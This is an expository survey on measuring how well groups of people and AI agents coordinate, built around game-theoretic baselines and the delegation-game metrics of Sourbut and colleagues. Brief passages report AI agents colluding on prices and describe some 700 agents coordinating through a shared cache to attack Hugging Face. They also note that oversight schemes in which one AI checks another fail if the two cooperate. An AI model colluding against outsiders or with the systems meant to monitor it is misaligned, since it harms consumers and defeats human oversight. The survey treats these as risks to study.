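# Measuring Coordination Capacity Among Humans and AI Systems

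## Why the number of people and AI systems does not settle how well they coordinate

Coordination capacity is the extent to which a group of people and AI systems can act together to get results that its members would not get by each acting alone. It can be measured as the share of the available gains from joint action that the group can achieve on a stated family of tasks. The members may be people, organisations or AI agents. An AI agent is a program, now usually based on a large language model, that chooses actions for a person or organisation, called its principal.

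Economists and political scientists have long studied why parties who would all gain from an arrangement so often fail to reach it. Computer scientists study the same problem in software, in the field of multi-agent systems, and since about 2020 a field called cooperative AI has tried to study people and machines together. Five properties of a group affect whether its members can reach such an arrangement: how far their goals overlap, how well they communicate, whether they can make promises that others have reason to believe, how accurately they can predict and check one another (mutual transparency), and which rules, norms and bodies they share (institutions). All five are much harder to measure than the number of members, so it is tempting to use that number instead.

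### Four cases of delegation

One scheme does sort groups by number. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, ask how many humans hand over a task and how many AI systems take it on. The answer gives four cases, and each label puts the humans first:

- single/single: one person delegates to one system
- single/multi: one person delegates to several systems
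- multi/single: several people delegate to one system
- multi/multi: several people delegate to several systems

The number of people and AI systems shows where a new kind of problem begins, but not how well a particular group will handle it. Critch and Krueger used this count to point out that most technical work on catastrophic risk from AI had dealt with one human and one system, a case they expected to be short-lived. Once a single person can delegate effectively to a powerful system, outsiders will want a share in controlling it, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators can also earn money by selling copies, and rival research groups will try to reproduce what it does. Critch and Krueger call this the multiplicity thesis. They leave open how well people would cope. As a hopeful example, they cite the Montreal Protocol, which countries signed fourteen years after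 scientists found that CFCs damage the ozone layer. As a discouraging one, they cite the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which arose from the trading algorithms of competing firms.

Counting people and AI systems also requires a prior judgment about how well their parts coordinate. A "single human stakeholder" can be a whole institution if it is internally aligned and organised well enough for an AI system to model it as one person, and Critch and Krueger say that when this holds is an open research question. They distinguish AI systems by bandwidth, counting them as separate when each has fast connections among its own sensors, processors and actuators but only slow connections to the others. So a ministry counts as one stakeholder if it already coordinates well, and a cluster of machines counts as one system if its parts already exchange information quickly enough.

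### Copies and rivals

A thousand copies of one model under one operator are plausibly easier to coordinate than three agents that belong to three rival firms. The copies have the same training, can receive the same instructions, and have one party answering for them all, so they may well act as a unit. The three agents may have learned different habits, and their principals may gain from hiding information or from being first to break an agreement. Large groups of copies are also cheap to make, because developers can duplicate software at will and spread the cost of training over millions of instances, as Hammond, Chan and colleagues note in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025).

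The problem of how to count agents also arises in law, when deciding whom to hold responsible. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine an assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to repair a home internet connection, which could count as one agent or eighteen. They compare this to identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna is blamed for whatever either of them does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two. But if each twin is content as long as either gets what she wants, the law has to treat them as one, because punishing one while the other prospers deters neither. Arbel and colleagues conclude that the boundaries between agents should follow the structure of goals, not the boundaries of models or running instances. Their argument is about liability, but it also applies to coordination, because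 we have to examine the goals of people and AI systems before we can know how many agents to count.

Some experimental evidence supports the contrast between copies and rivals. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents coordinate with a partner they have never practised with. Frontier models struggled even in minimal games, largely because they understood the coordination problem poorly and reasoned weakly about their partner's beliefs. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), summarising this study in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, report that the agents did well with copies of their own model and badly with other models.

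Sharing a base model does not guarantee that AI systems will coordinate well. Hammond and colleagues trained one version of GPT-3.5 on the American convention of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The base models without this training failed to coordinate in 2 of 40 simulations. The specialised pair failed in 31 of 40, even though both drivers had the same goal of clearing the road. The sample is small and the model is old, so the exact rates matter less than the mechanism. A modest difference in training left the two versions with incompatible habits and no opportunity to agree on one.

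### Holding the number fixed, and changing it

The cleanest test keeps the number of agents constant and changes something else. In the experiment by Abrahamsson and colleagues, every run has four agents. Two of them each hold half of a small arithmetic problem. Each receives a number, which its partner does not have, and must add up its digits, then report the product of its own result and its partner's. All four agents can write to a shared store, but the instructions describe it as a convenience for the agent's own work and never mention that other agents exist. An agent can succeed by saving its half, checking the store again, noticing an entry it did not write, and using it.

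Some of the nine models never saved an intermediate result, others did so in every run, and the pattern did not follow the vendors' product tiers. Agents running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read one another's entries in 50 of 50 runs when the instructions included the sentence "check your workspace again before submitting", and in 1 of 50 when they did not. A second, independently written version of the experiment gave the same two figures. When the researchers made each store private, the number of runs in which both partners found the answer fell from 49 of 50 to none in one version and from 47 to none in the other. The task is small, and Abrahamsson and colleagues caution that an agent can read a stranger's entry without intending to cooperate. Still, the group had four members throughout, so its size does not explain these differences.

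Group size still matters. *Silo-Bench* (2026) splits the information for a task among *k* agents and compares their success rate, SR(*k*), with that of one agent who holds all of it. The loss is 1 − SR(*k*)/SR(1). It is between 15% and 49% with two agents, and with fifty it reaches 80 to 100% on the two harder levels of task. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), doubling the number of agents from 10 to 20 lowered efficiency for nearly every model, but by very different amounts. Efficiency fell from 99.8% to 73.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 95.4% to 46.8% for o3-mini.

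Other comparisons suggest that how a group works matters more than its size. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) covers more than 25,000 runs with 4 to 256 agents. Among strong models, the choice of protocol (the rules for who acts when and who decides) accounted for 44% of the differences in quality, and the choice of model for about 14%. Enlarging a team beyond 64 agents brought no improvement. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) attributes results to how well a team's structure fits its task. Agents under a central coordinator did better than a single agent on structured financial reasoning, while agents working independently did 70% worse on planning tasks whose steps depend on one another. *PACE* (2026) pools 358 comparisons between multi-agent systems and one quick attempt by a single agent, and the groups did better in 37% of them. Gains appeared in some areas, including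 work that splits into parallel parts.

Group size seems to make coordination harder, by an amount that depends on the model, the protocol and the task. A description of a group should include its size. These benchmarks mostly concern teams with a common objective, so they don't cover the trouble that rival firms would have coordinating with each other. Game theory has better terms for describing that problem.

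### Three games with two players

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) uses small games to separate the obstacles to cooperation. In each game, two players, Row and Column, each choose between two options. The table lists Row's payoff first in every pair.

| Game (option A / option B) | Both choose A | Row A, Column B | Row B, Column A | Both choose B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
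| Stag Hunt (Stag / Hare) | 1, 1 | −1.2, 0 | 0, −1.2 | 0, 0 |
| Chicken (Swerve / Straight) | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma (Cooperate / Defect) | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

All three games have two players, and the outer columns are identical because each player gets 1 when both choose A and nothing when both choose B. The games differ only in their payoffs when one player chooses A and the other chooses B, which is enough to create three different problems.

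A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own choice. The Stag Hunt has two in which nobody randomises. If both players hunt the stag, one who switches to hare drops from 1 to 0. If both hunt hare, one who switches to stag drops from 0 to −1.2. Both players prefer hunting the stag together, but each needs assurance that the other will join in, because the stag is the better bet only for a player who puts the chance of that above 6/11, or about 55%.

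In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. If neither driver randomises, the equilibria are the two outcomes in which exactly one swerves, and each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves. The average payoff is 1 in every outcome except the crash, so the pair does equally well in either equilibrium but risks a crash if the drivers fail to settle on one. If each decides by tossing a fair coin, which is also an equilibrium, they crash one time in four and the average payoff falls to 0.75.

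In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting gives a player 0.5 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to defect, which gives each of them 0, although each would get 1 if both cooperated. Assurance does not help here, because a player who is certain that the other will cooperate still does best by defecting.

### Four capabilities and five dimensions

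Dafoe and colleagues name four capabilities that help parties out of such situations. *Understanding* means taking proper account of the consequences of one's actions, of other agents' behaviour, and of the beliefs and preferences behind that behaviour. In their example, a researcher is happy to work on either of two problems as long as a colleague joins in. If the researcher does not know which problem the colleague prefers, they may end up working on different ones, and both lose. *Communication* resolves the Stag Hunt because a player who announces "stag" and is believed has every reason to follow through. It may achieve little in Chicken, where a driver who hears "I am going straight" can pretend not to have heard.

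*Commitment* works where talk does not. If one driver credibly commits to going straight, the other's best reply is to swerve. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can secure cooperation by promising to cooperate if and only if the other does. *Institutions* are sets of rules, from driving conventions to legal systems, and they can change the game itself. If a rule fines anyone who defects 0.6, cooperating becomes the better choice whatever the other player does, because it yields 1 instead of 0.9 against a cooperator and −0.5 instead of −0.6 against a defector.

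The five dimensions of coordination capacity map onto this list, with two adjustments.

| Dimension | Place in the scheme of Dafoe and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Goal overlap | A feature of the situation: the degree of common or conflicting interest |
| Communication | Communication |
| Credible commitment | Commitment |
| Mutual transparency | The part of understanding that concerns other agents |
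| Shared institutions | Institutions |

Goal overlap is a feature of the parties' situation, not a capability. It ranges from pure common interest, where whatever helps one party helps all, to pure conflict, where one party's gain is always another's loss. In between are mixed-motive situations, where interests partly agree and partly clash. Dafoe and colleagues point out that two players with two options each can face 144 distinct games when payoffs are simple rankings, and that the overwhelming majority of these games contain some common interest. Overlap is worth measuring separately from skill because parties that share a goal completely can still fail to coordinate, as the two specialised drivers did.

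Mutual transparency is narrower than understanding. It covers how well the parties can predict one another and how far they can check one another, for instance by reading each other's program code. Knowing what one's own actions lead to is part of general competence instead, because an agent alone in the world would still need it.

These categories are hard to separate. A fine changes payoffs, so an institution can look like a rise in goal overlap unless the measurer specifies which payoffs count as the starting point. Dafoe and colleagues also observe that effective institutions often work by improving understanding, communication and commitment. More of a capability does not always help. In a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated a known number of times, players who know enough about each other's reasoning can work backwards from the last round, where defection can't be punished later, and conclude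 that they should defect from the start. Players who look less far ahead may keep cooperating.

The five-part scheme is a proposed synthesis of published work rather than an existing standard. It takes four capabilities from Dafoe and colleagues, narrows understanding to mutual transparency, and adds goal overlap as a fifth measure. The proposal is to measure all five in the same group, which no established instrument does.

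### Why a high value is not always good

The payoff tables cover only the players. In the story behind the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players are two suspects, and the prosecutor loses when they cooperate. A figure for coordination capacity is hard to interpret without knowing whose gains it counts and who else the group can affect.

Hammond and colleagues classify the failures of groups of AI agents by the agents' objectives and by whether cooperation among them is desirable. Miscoordination is failure among agents with the same objective, as with the two drivers. Conflict, which they define broadly, is any outcome in a mixed-motive situation where at least one party could do better without making another worse off. They cite a test called GovSim, in which language models share a fishery, a pasture or the right to pollute; even the most advanced models prevented the resource from collapsing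 only 54% of the time. Collusion is coordination that benefits the participants at the expense of others. After German petrol stations began adopting price-setting algorithms in 2017, investigators found that adoption had raised margins by 28% in duopolies.

Greater coordination capacity helps prevent miscoordination and conflict, but it also makes collusion easier. The introductory essay *Cooperative AI*, by an employee of the Cooperative AI Foundation, grants that the abilities that serve cooperation also serve deception, manipulation and extortion. For example, the ability to commit to an action can settle a game of Chicken, but it can also make a threat believable. Several AI safety proposals use one system to check another, and they depend on the two not cooperating. Unwanted coordination has already happened at scale. Abrahamsson and colleagues recount how, in July 2026, roughly 700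 agents organised through a shared software cache and took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about others. They do not expect the same of conflict and collusion, because those problems come from the agents' objectives, and more capable agents may make the outcome worse.

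## Defining the quantity: group, task, baseline and best achievable result

To measure how well a group coordinates, an assessor needs three results for the same task: what the group achieved, what its members would get if each acted for itself (the baseline), and the best they could get by acting together. Coordination capacity is then

(achieved − baseline) / (best achievable − baseline)

A group scores 0 if it does only as well as its members would separately, 1 if it achieves the best result possible through joint action, and below 0 if its members get in each other's way. The group's result, the baseline and the best achievable result are all measured as welfare, which combines the parties' payoffs into one number, their average unless stated otherwise.

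Researchers already use ratios of this form for narrower purposes. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) studies pricing algorithms that learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. Its collusion index is 0 when sellers earn competitive profits and 1 when they earn monopoly profits. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar scale for games between language models.

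### Two cars and two routes

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) gives the most careful treatment of the general case. In a delegation game, every principal has one agent, and the agents choose all the actions. Each outcome has one set of payoffs for the agents and another for the principals, and these can differ.

In their example, two self-driving cars each choose a route for a passenger. Route A, the motorway, gives a car a payoff of 6, and route B, along the beach, gives 2. If both cars take the same route, congestion reduces each car's payoff by 3 on A or by 2 on B.

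| Routes (first car, second car) | Cars' payoffs | Cars' average | Passengers' payoffs | Passengers' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 3, 3 | 3 | 2, 3 | 2.5 |
| A, B | 6, 2 | 4 | 3, 3 | 3 |
| B, A | 2, 6 | 4 | 4, 6 | 5 |
| B, B | 0, 0 | 0 | 3, 0 | 1.5 |

A car does better on A whatever the other car does. It gets 3 instead of 2 if the other is on A, and 6 instead of 0 if the other is on B. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore for both to take A, which gives an average of 3. The best available average is 4, when one car takes A and the other takes B. The ideal would be 6, with each car alone on A, but both cars cannot have that at once.

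If the cars split up on half of their journeys and both take A on the rest, they average 3.5 and score (3.5 − 3) / (4 − 3) = 0.5. Cars that reliably take turns on A average 4 and score 1. Cars that always split up in the same way also score 1, because the average doesn't depend on which car gets the better result. If both cars always took B, they would score −3.

### Choosing the group and the tasks

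The score describes a group rather than a single model. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, all ten agents in a run use the same model, while *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) puts models from four providers into one simulated market. Results from copies of one model cannot substitute for results from a group of models from different providers. An assessor therefore has to list the models, the instructions they receive, the people who can intervene, and the channels that connect them.

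The choice of tasks can change the same group's score. If congestion on the motorway reduced each car's payoff by 1 instead of 3, both cars on A would get 5. Both taking A would still be the equilibrium, but it would also be the best result, so the cars would have nothing to gain by coordinating. With a penalty of 2.1, they could gain an average of 0.1 each by splitting up, and with a penalty of 3.9, an average of 1.9 each. A score means little unless the assessor states which penalties the test included and how often each came up.

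### Whose welfare counts

In the route game, the passengers' preferences differ slightly from their cars' preferences. The first passenger prefers the beach road, but the first car prefers the motorway. If both cars take A, the passengers average 2.5. Their best possible average is 5, which they get when the first car takes B and the second takes A.

Cars that always split up score 1 by their own payoffs, but their passengers' score depends on which car takes A. If the first car always takes A, the passengers average 3 and score (3 − 2.5) / (5 − 2.5) = 0.2. If the cars take turns, the passengers score 0.6, and if the first car always takes B, they score 1. Sourbut and colleagues also work through the case where the cars average 3.5. The passengers' average can then be anywhere from 2.75 to about 4.56, depending on which car gives way.

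A group's gain can become a net loss when outsiders are counted. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) includes a simulated market in which two sellers each earn 44.6 at the competitive equilibrium and 67.5 if they price together as a monopoly would. Sellers who each earned 60 would score 0.67. But in a market like this, raising prices above the competitive level takes more from buyers than it gives to sellers, so the score would be negative if it also counted buyers. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that pricing agents built on language models quickly reached prices above the competitive level on their own.

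Even among the sellers, a single group score can hide differences in who gains. *Who Leads and Who Collects* distinguishes the firm that raises the price from the firm that profits from the rise. An assessor should therefore report each party's gain alongside the group's score.

### What a group can do and what it tends to do

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, a call for research proposals, distinguishes capabilities (what a system can do) from propensities (what it tends to do). The two can differ greatly. In the shared-store experiment described earlier, agents running GPT-6 Astra could find and use a partner's work, but they almost never did so without a reminder to check the store again.

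Capability and propensity require different tests. To measure capability, an assessor tries many instructions and incentives and takes the best result. That result is a lower limit, since an untried instruction might do better. To measure propensity, the assessor uses the instructions that the agents will meet in practice and averages the results. The exact wording of these instructions matters, since Fish and colleagues found that seemingly harmless phrases substantially changed how far prices rose. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) similarly distinguishes competence (having a capability) from performance (showing it). A poor result in one test may reflect poor performance rather than a lack of competence.

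More of a capability normally helps, but a propensity can be too weak or too strong. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, turn this into a model of success on a single task. In the standard model of capability, the chance of success is

σ(*a*(*θ* − *b*))

where *θ* is the system's level, *b* is the difficulty of the task, *a* controls how sharply success rises, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The chance of success keeps rising with *θ*. For a propensity they multiply two such curves,

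σ(*a*(*θ* − *l*)) × σ(*a*(*u* − *θ*))

and rescale the product so that it peaks at 1. Success is likely only between a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u*. Their example is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth the most on average, and a system will miss it if it is reckless or if it is too cautious.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested six families of language models and found that propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks. Capabilities and propensities together predicted behaviour better than either alone. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extends the approach to further traits. These methods measure individual systems, so they can describe the members of a group but do not yet measure the group itself.

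Willingness to cooperate plausibly has an upper limit of this kind. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* warns against confusing cooperativeness with pure altruism, because few people would deploy an exploitable agent that always cooperates in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If such an agent is paired with one that always defects, then under the payoffs given earlier the cooperator gets −0.5 and the defector gets 1.5. The pair's average is 0.5, halfway between mutual defection at 0 and mutual cooperation at 1, even though the cooperator would have done better by defecting.

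### Why the baseline is the worst equilibrium

The route game has only one equilibrium, so its baseline is easy to find. Many games have several equilibria, and for these Sourbut and colleagues use the one with the lowest welfare as the baseline. This follows the price of anarchy, which compares the best possible outcome with the worst equilibrium.

In the Stag Hunt, both players hunting the stag (1 each) and both hunting hare (0 each) are equilibria. The baseline should be the worse one, because settling on the better one takes coordination, even between players whose interests agree. If the baseline were the better equilibrium, it would equal the best achievable result. The formula would then divide by zero, and two players stuck hunting hare would appear to have no coordination problem. With the worse equilibrium as the baseline, a pair that always hunts the stag scores 1 and a pair that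 always hunts hare scores 0.

The drawback of this choice is that two copies of a model may both pick the stag simply because their training contained many discussions of the game, and they will still get full marks. An assessor who wants to know what a channel or an agreement adds could instead run the same agents without it and use that result as the baseline. For these copies the observed baseline would already be 1, so the channel or agreement could not improve on it. Both figures are useful, but they measure different things and can't be compared directly.

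The score also depends on which equilibria the assessor looks for. In Chicken, if the assessor includes the equilibrium in which each driver tosses a coin, the baseline is 0.75 and a pair that averages 0.9 scores 0.6. If the assessor leaves it out, the baseline equals the best result and no score can be calculated. Sourbut and colleagues left randomised choices out of their experiments because no available method finds all the relevant equilibria at scale.

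The baseline must also leave out any help the assessor wants to credit to the group. If the assessor treats the fine in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma as part of the original game, the baseline rises to the best result and the fine seems to achieve nothing. Sourbut and colleagues therefore keep the game fixed and count anything that helps the agents get better results, including promises, messages and norms, as part of how they play it.

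### Individual mistakes

The basic formula assumes that each agent pursues its own payoff without error. Real agents make mistakes, so a group of them may do worse than any equilibrium. To allow for this, Sourbut and colleagues first measure each agent's individual capability. They hold the other agents' choices fixed and calculate where the agent's payoff falls on a scale from the worst it could get (0) to the best (1). In the route game, A is always the best reply and B the worst, so a car that picks A nine times in ten has an individual capability of 0.9.

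Four figures then define the group's collective capabilities, or CC:

- *w* is the welfare that the agents reliably achieve
- *w*₀ is the welfare in the worst equilibrium of agents who make no mistakes
- *w*ₑ is the lowest welfare they could reach while each makes mistakes of its usual size
- *w*ₘ is the best achievable welfare

The measure is

CC = (*w* − *w*ₑ) / (*w*ₘ − *w*₀)

If nobody makes mistakes, *w*ₑ equals *w*₀ and this is the basic formula again.

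Small errors in the route game don't lower *w*ₑ. If the cars' individual capabilities are 0.9 and 0.7, *w*ₑ is still 3, because the average goes up when one car strays onto B while the other stays on A. An average of 3.5 then gives a CC of 0.5, as before. Larger errors by both cars do lower *w*ₑ. If each picks A only half the time, they sometimes meet on B, and *w*ₑ falls to 2.75. If two such cars still average 3.5, their CC is 0.75, because cooperation has also made up for their mistakes. The most they can average on this account is 3.75, which would give them a CC of 1, so a group can get the top score by doing as well as its members' individual skill allows.

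In other games, small errors do more harm. Sourbut and colleagues prove that, however small the error, there is a game in which flawless agents would all get their ideal result but slightly imperfect ones could end up close to the worst. An assessor who ignores individual error in such a game may mistake a lack of skill for a lack of cooperation.

### How much the principals can lose

The agents' welfare matters mainly for what it means for the people they act for. Sourbut and colleagues derive an upper limit on the principals' loss, which is the gap between the best average the principals could have had and the one they get:

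loss ≤ (4*K*/*n*) × Σ *s*ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + *r* × [(*w*₀ − *w*ₑ) + (1 − CC)(*w*ₘ − *w*₀)] + *R*

In words, the loss is no larger than the sum of four parts:

- **Agents that want something else.** IAᵢ is individual alignment, a number from 0 to 1 for how similar agent *i*'s preferences are to its principal's. The formula weights each shortfall by *s*ᵢ, the strength of that principal's preferences. *n* is the number of principals, and *K* is a constant that depends on how one measures the distance between preferences.
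- **Individual mistakes.** This is the drop from *w*₀ to *w*ₑ.
- **Gains left on the table.** This is the share of the possible gains that the agents fail to realise together.
- **Mismatched stakes.** The factor *r* converts the agents' payoffs into the principals'. If one principal has much more at stake than its agent's payoffs suggest, no single *r* fits everyone, and *R* covers the difference. It disappears, for a suitable *r*, when the ratio of stakes is the same for every pair or when all the agents have identical preferences.

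Agents can be perfectly skilled, cooperate perfectly and share their own principals' preferences, yet still miss the best average result for the principals because of mismatched stakes. An agent whose payoffs are on a larger scale may count for more in the agents' average than its principal does in the principals' average. Perfect agents do guarantee an outcome in which no principal could do better without another doing worse.

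If the passengers wanted exactly what their cars want, the limit would be tight. With no individual errors and a CC of 0.5, the passengers would lose at most 0.5, which is the gap between 4 and 3.5. The limit is much looser for the actual passengers because the term for the difference between what they and their cars want adds about 2.3, under the simple distance measure that Sourbut and colleagues use for this example. By comparison, the passengers' average can never fall more than 3.5 below its best.

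They also checked the relationship in randomly generated games. Raising any one of their measures while holding the others at 0.9 raised the principals' average welfare. However, the limit was looser in larger games and when the other measures were low. The limit is more useful for showing where losses can come from than for predicting their size.

### Why agents must be observed both alone and together

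So far the assessor has known every payoff, but in practice there may be only a record of what the agents did and everyone's payoffs. Alignment is fairly easy to estimate from this record because it depends only on payoffs, and any varied sample of outcomes shows whether two parties tend to prefer the same ones. Capabilities are harder to estimate because they determine which outcomes appear in the record. If two cars always take A together, the observer never sees that splitting up would have given a payoff of 4.

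An observer who watches the cars only together also cannot tell whether a pair that averages 3 consists of two flawless but selfish cars, whose CC is 0, or two careless cars with a *w*ₑ of 2.75, whose CC is 0.25. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing how well each car does alone. Watching the cars only separately would show their individual skill but not how they cooperate.

Sourbut and colleagues therefore assume observations of both kinds and payoffs that are never negative. If the observations are numerous and varied enough, the lowest welfare the agents reach together divided by the highest is an upper limit on their collective capabilities. The researchers tested such estimates on 100 random games with between ten and ten thousand outcomes and found alignment far easier to infer than capabilities.

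The upper limit can be far above the true CC. Suppose two flawless cars have a CC of 0.5 and their average payoffs over many stretches of driving range from 3.5 to 4. The upper limit is then 3.5/4, or 0.875. Adding 100 points to every payoff would raise it above 0.99, even though the driving is the same. The basic formula avoids this problem because subtracting the baseline removes any constant added to the payoffs.

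In a laboratory, researchers can learn more than they would by observation alone if they replace part of the group with software. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, ten agents complete tasks that each require four pieces of information, most of which other agents hold. Agents lose nothing by asking or sending, and all are instructed to maximise the group's revenue. On their own, agents running OpenAI's o3 completed 17% as many tasks as a simple cooperative script. They reached 95% when software answered every request truthfully and they only had to ask and submit, but 15% when software made the requests and they only had to answer. The agents were competent at requesting information and submitting tasks, so the shortfall came from their failure to send information to others.

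The same method gives a less clear result for o3-mini. Its agents reached 50% without automation and answered about 95% of the requests they received, but they reached only 17% when requests were automated. The automation seems to have changed their behavior, so the 17% does not reflect only their willingness to share. Replacing part of a group can change how the other agents behave, so the assessor should check that they still act as before.

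### When nobody can compute the best result

The best achievable result is obvious in a game with four outcomes, but it may be impossible to find in a software project or a negotiation, so the assessor needs a substitute. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* uses the result of a script in which each agent asks every holder for every missing piece, sends whatever others request, and submits each task as soon as it is complete. The script finishes 204 tasks in 20 rounds. An agent acting alone would finish almost nothing, because if the hundred pieces start evenly divided, the chance that it already holds all four pieces for a task is about 1 in 19,000. The baseline is therefore close to zero, and the published percentages are nearly the same as coordination capacity.

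The script may not produce the best achievable result, however. The published rules set no limit on sending, let senders keep a copy, and seem to allow sending pieces that nobody has requested. If so, the agents could send everything to everyone in the first round and then finish two tasks each in every later round, for a total of about 380. o3-mini's 103 tasks would then be 27% of the best result instead of 50%. The ranking of the models would not change, but it would be wrong to read 50% as halfway to the best achievable result.

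If the best achievable result is estimated from the best known strategy, the score may be too high, because a better strategy may exist; if it is replaced by a proven upper limit, the score may be too low. Reporting both scores gives a range that contains the true one. Suppose the baseline is 40, a group achieves 70, the best known strategy achieves 90, and no strategy can exceed 120. The group's score then lies between 0.375 and 0.6. The ideal welfare, in which every party gets its favourite outcome, is always a valid upper limit but often a crude one, and in the route game using it would reduce a perfect score to a third.

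### When the baseline is almost as good as the best

In some tasks, agents have little to gain by coordinating. *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs* (2026) compares the total cost two agents incur in a network when each chooses selfishly to the lowest total cost possible. In scenarios with few or a moderate number of opportunities to cooperate, the total cost in even the worst equilibrium was on average only 0.6% to 1.7% above the optimum.

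The formula becomes unstable here because it divides by the gap, which is very small. An error of half a percentage point in measuring the group's cost moves the score by 0.3 when the gap is 1.7%, and by more than 0.8 when the gap is 0.6%. It makes sense to report the gap itself and leave out tasks where it is no larger than the measurement error.

Averaging scores across tasks gives a task with almost nothing at stake as much weight as one with a great deal at stake. Suppose a group gains 5 out of a possible 10 on one task and loses 0.1 on another where it could have gained 0.1. Its scores are 0.5 and −1, which average to −0.25. Dividing the total gain by the total possible gain instead gives 4.9/10.1, or about 0.49, which describes the group's performance much more fairly. This method only works if the payoffs on the two tasks are in the same units.

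### When the parties do not agree on what welfare is

An average is one of several defensible ways to combine payoffs. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) compares it with two others. Rawlsian welfare is the payoff of the party who does worst. Nash welfare multiplies the parties' gains over their lowest possible payoffs, which favours balanced outcomes. The three measures largely agree across the benchmark's scenarios, but they differ in Chicken. In that game, mutual cooperation often has the same average payoff as only one driver giving way, but it scores higher on the other two measures.

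The choice of welfare measure can move a score from one end of the scale to the other. In the earlier version of Chicken, a pair in which the same driver always swerves gets payoffs of 0.5 and 1.5. Their average payoff is 1, the best possible, so they score 1. Their Rawlsian welfare is the lower payoff, 0.5. That equals the Rawlsian welfare of the worst equilibrium, while the best result is 1, so they score 0.

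Such disagreement can itself cause coordination to fail. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) points out that principals may reasonably differ over which welfare function is fair and train their systems accordingly. When these systems interact, they may fail to agree on an outcome even though each is trying to be fair. An assessor who picks one welfare function in advance takes a side in that dispute, so it is better to report the score under each function that a party holds.

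If the parties' payoffs are not comparable at all, an assessor can still use a weaker test that doesn't require adding them together. Sourbut and colleagues regard cooperative success as mutual gain, so the test is whether every party does at least as well as at its own baseline and at least one does better. In the route game, this test is stricter than the average. If the same car always takes B, it gets 2 instead of the 3 it would have had on a crowded motorway, so the pair fails despite scoring 1. If the cars take turns, each averages 4 and the pair passes.

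## Measuring how far goals overlap

Goal overlap is how similar the parties' preferences are over the same set of outcomes. Sourbut and colleagues measure it in two ways, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Individual alignment, which appeared earlier in the limit on the principals' loss, measures how similar an agent's preferences are to its principal's. Collective alignment measures how similar preferences are across a group, such as all the agents or all the principals.

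### Putting preferences on the same scale

Two parties can have identical preferences but very different payoff numbers. In the route game, the first car's payoffs are 3, 6, 2 and 0 when the cars take A and A, A and B, B and A, or B and B. If its software doubled each payoff and added 10, giving 16, 22, 14 and 10, the car would still make the same choice in every situation, including choices between gambles. Comparing the two lists number by number would suggest a disagreement that doesn't exist.

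Normalising removes the arbitrary zero point and unit. For each party, the assessor subtracts the average payoff from every payoff, then divides each result by the square root of the sum of the squared results. Both lists above then become 0.06, 0.75, −0.17 and −0.64. Sourbut and colleagues prove that two parties get the same normalised list exactly when they have the same preferences.

### An agent and its principal

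Individual alignment is

IA = 1 − ½ ‖*v*ₐ − *v*ₚ‖

where *v*ₐ and *v*ₚ are the normalised lists of the agent and the principal, and ‖ ‖ is the length of the difference between them. Normalised lists have length 1, so they can be at most 2 apart, which happens when the preferences are exact opposites.

In the route game, the second passenger's payoffs (3, 3, 6 and 0) are close to the second car's (3, 2, 6 and 0), and their alignment is 0.90. The first passenger's favourite outcome (payoffs 2, 3, 4 and 3) is only the third best for the first car, and their alignment is 0.24.

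The distance between two normalised lists is √(2 − 2*ρ*), where *ρ* is the correlation between the two parties' payoffs. Uncorrelated payoffs therefore give an alignment of 0.29, not the 0.5 a reader might expect. This means the first car serves its passenger slightly worse than a car with unrelated preferences would.

### Several parties

For a group, Sourbut and colleagues imagine a party that cares only about the group's total welfare, and measure how far each real party is from it:

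CA = 1 − Σ (*s*ᵢ/*S*) ‖*g* − *v*ᵢ‖

- *v*ᵢ is party *i*'s normalised list
- *s*ᵢ is the strength of its preferences, which is the length the assessor divided by when normalising
- *S* is the sum of all the strengths
- *g* is the average of the normalised lists, weighted by strength

The table works this out for the two cars. Each car's average payoff is 2.75.

| Routes (first car, second car) | Payoffs minus 2.75 | Normalised, first car | Normalised, second car | Average *g* |
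|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| A, B | 3.25, −0.75 | 0.75 | −0.17 | 0.29 |
| B, A | −0.75, 3.25 | −0.17 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| B, B | −2.75, −2.75 | −0.64 | −0.64 | −0.64 |

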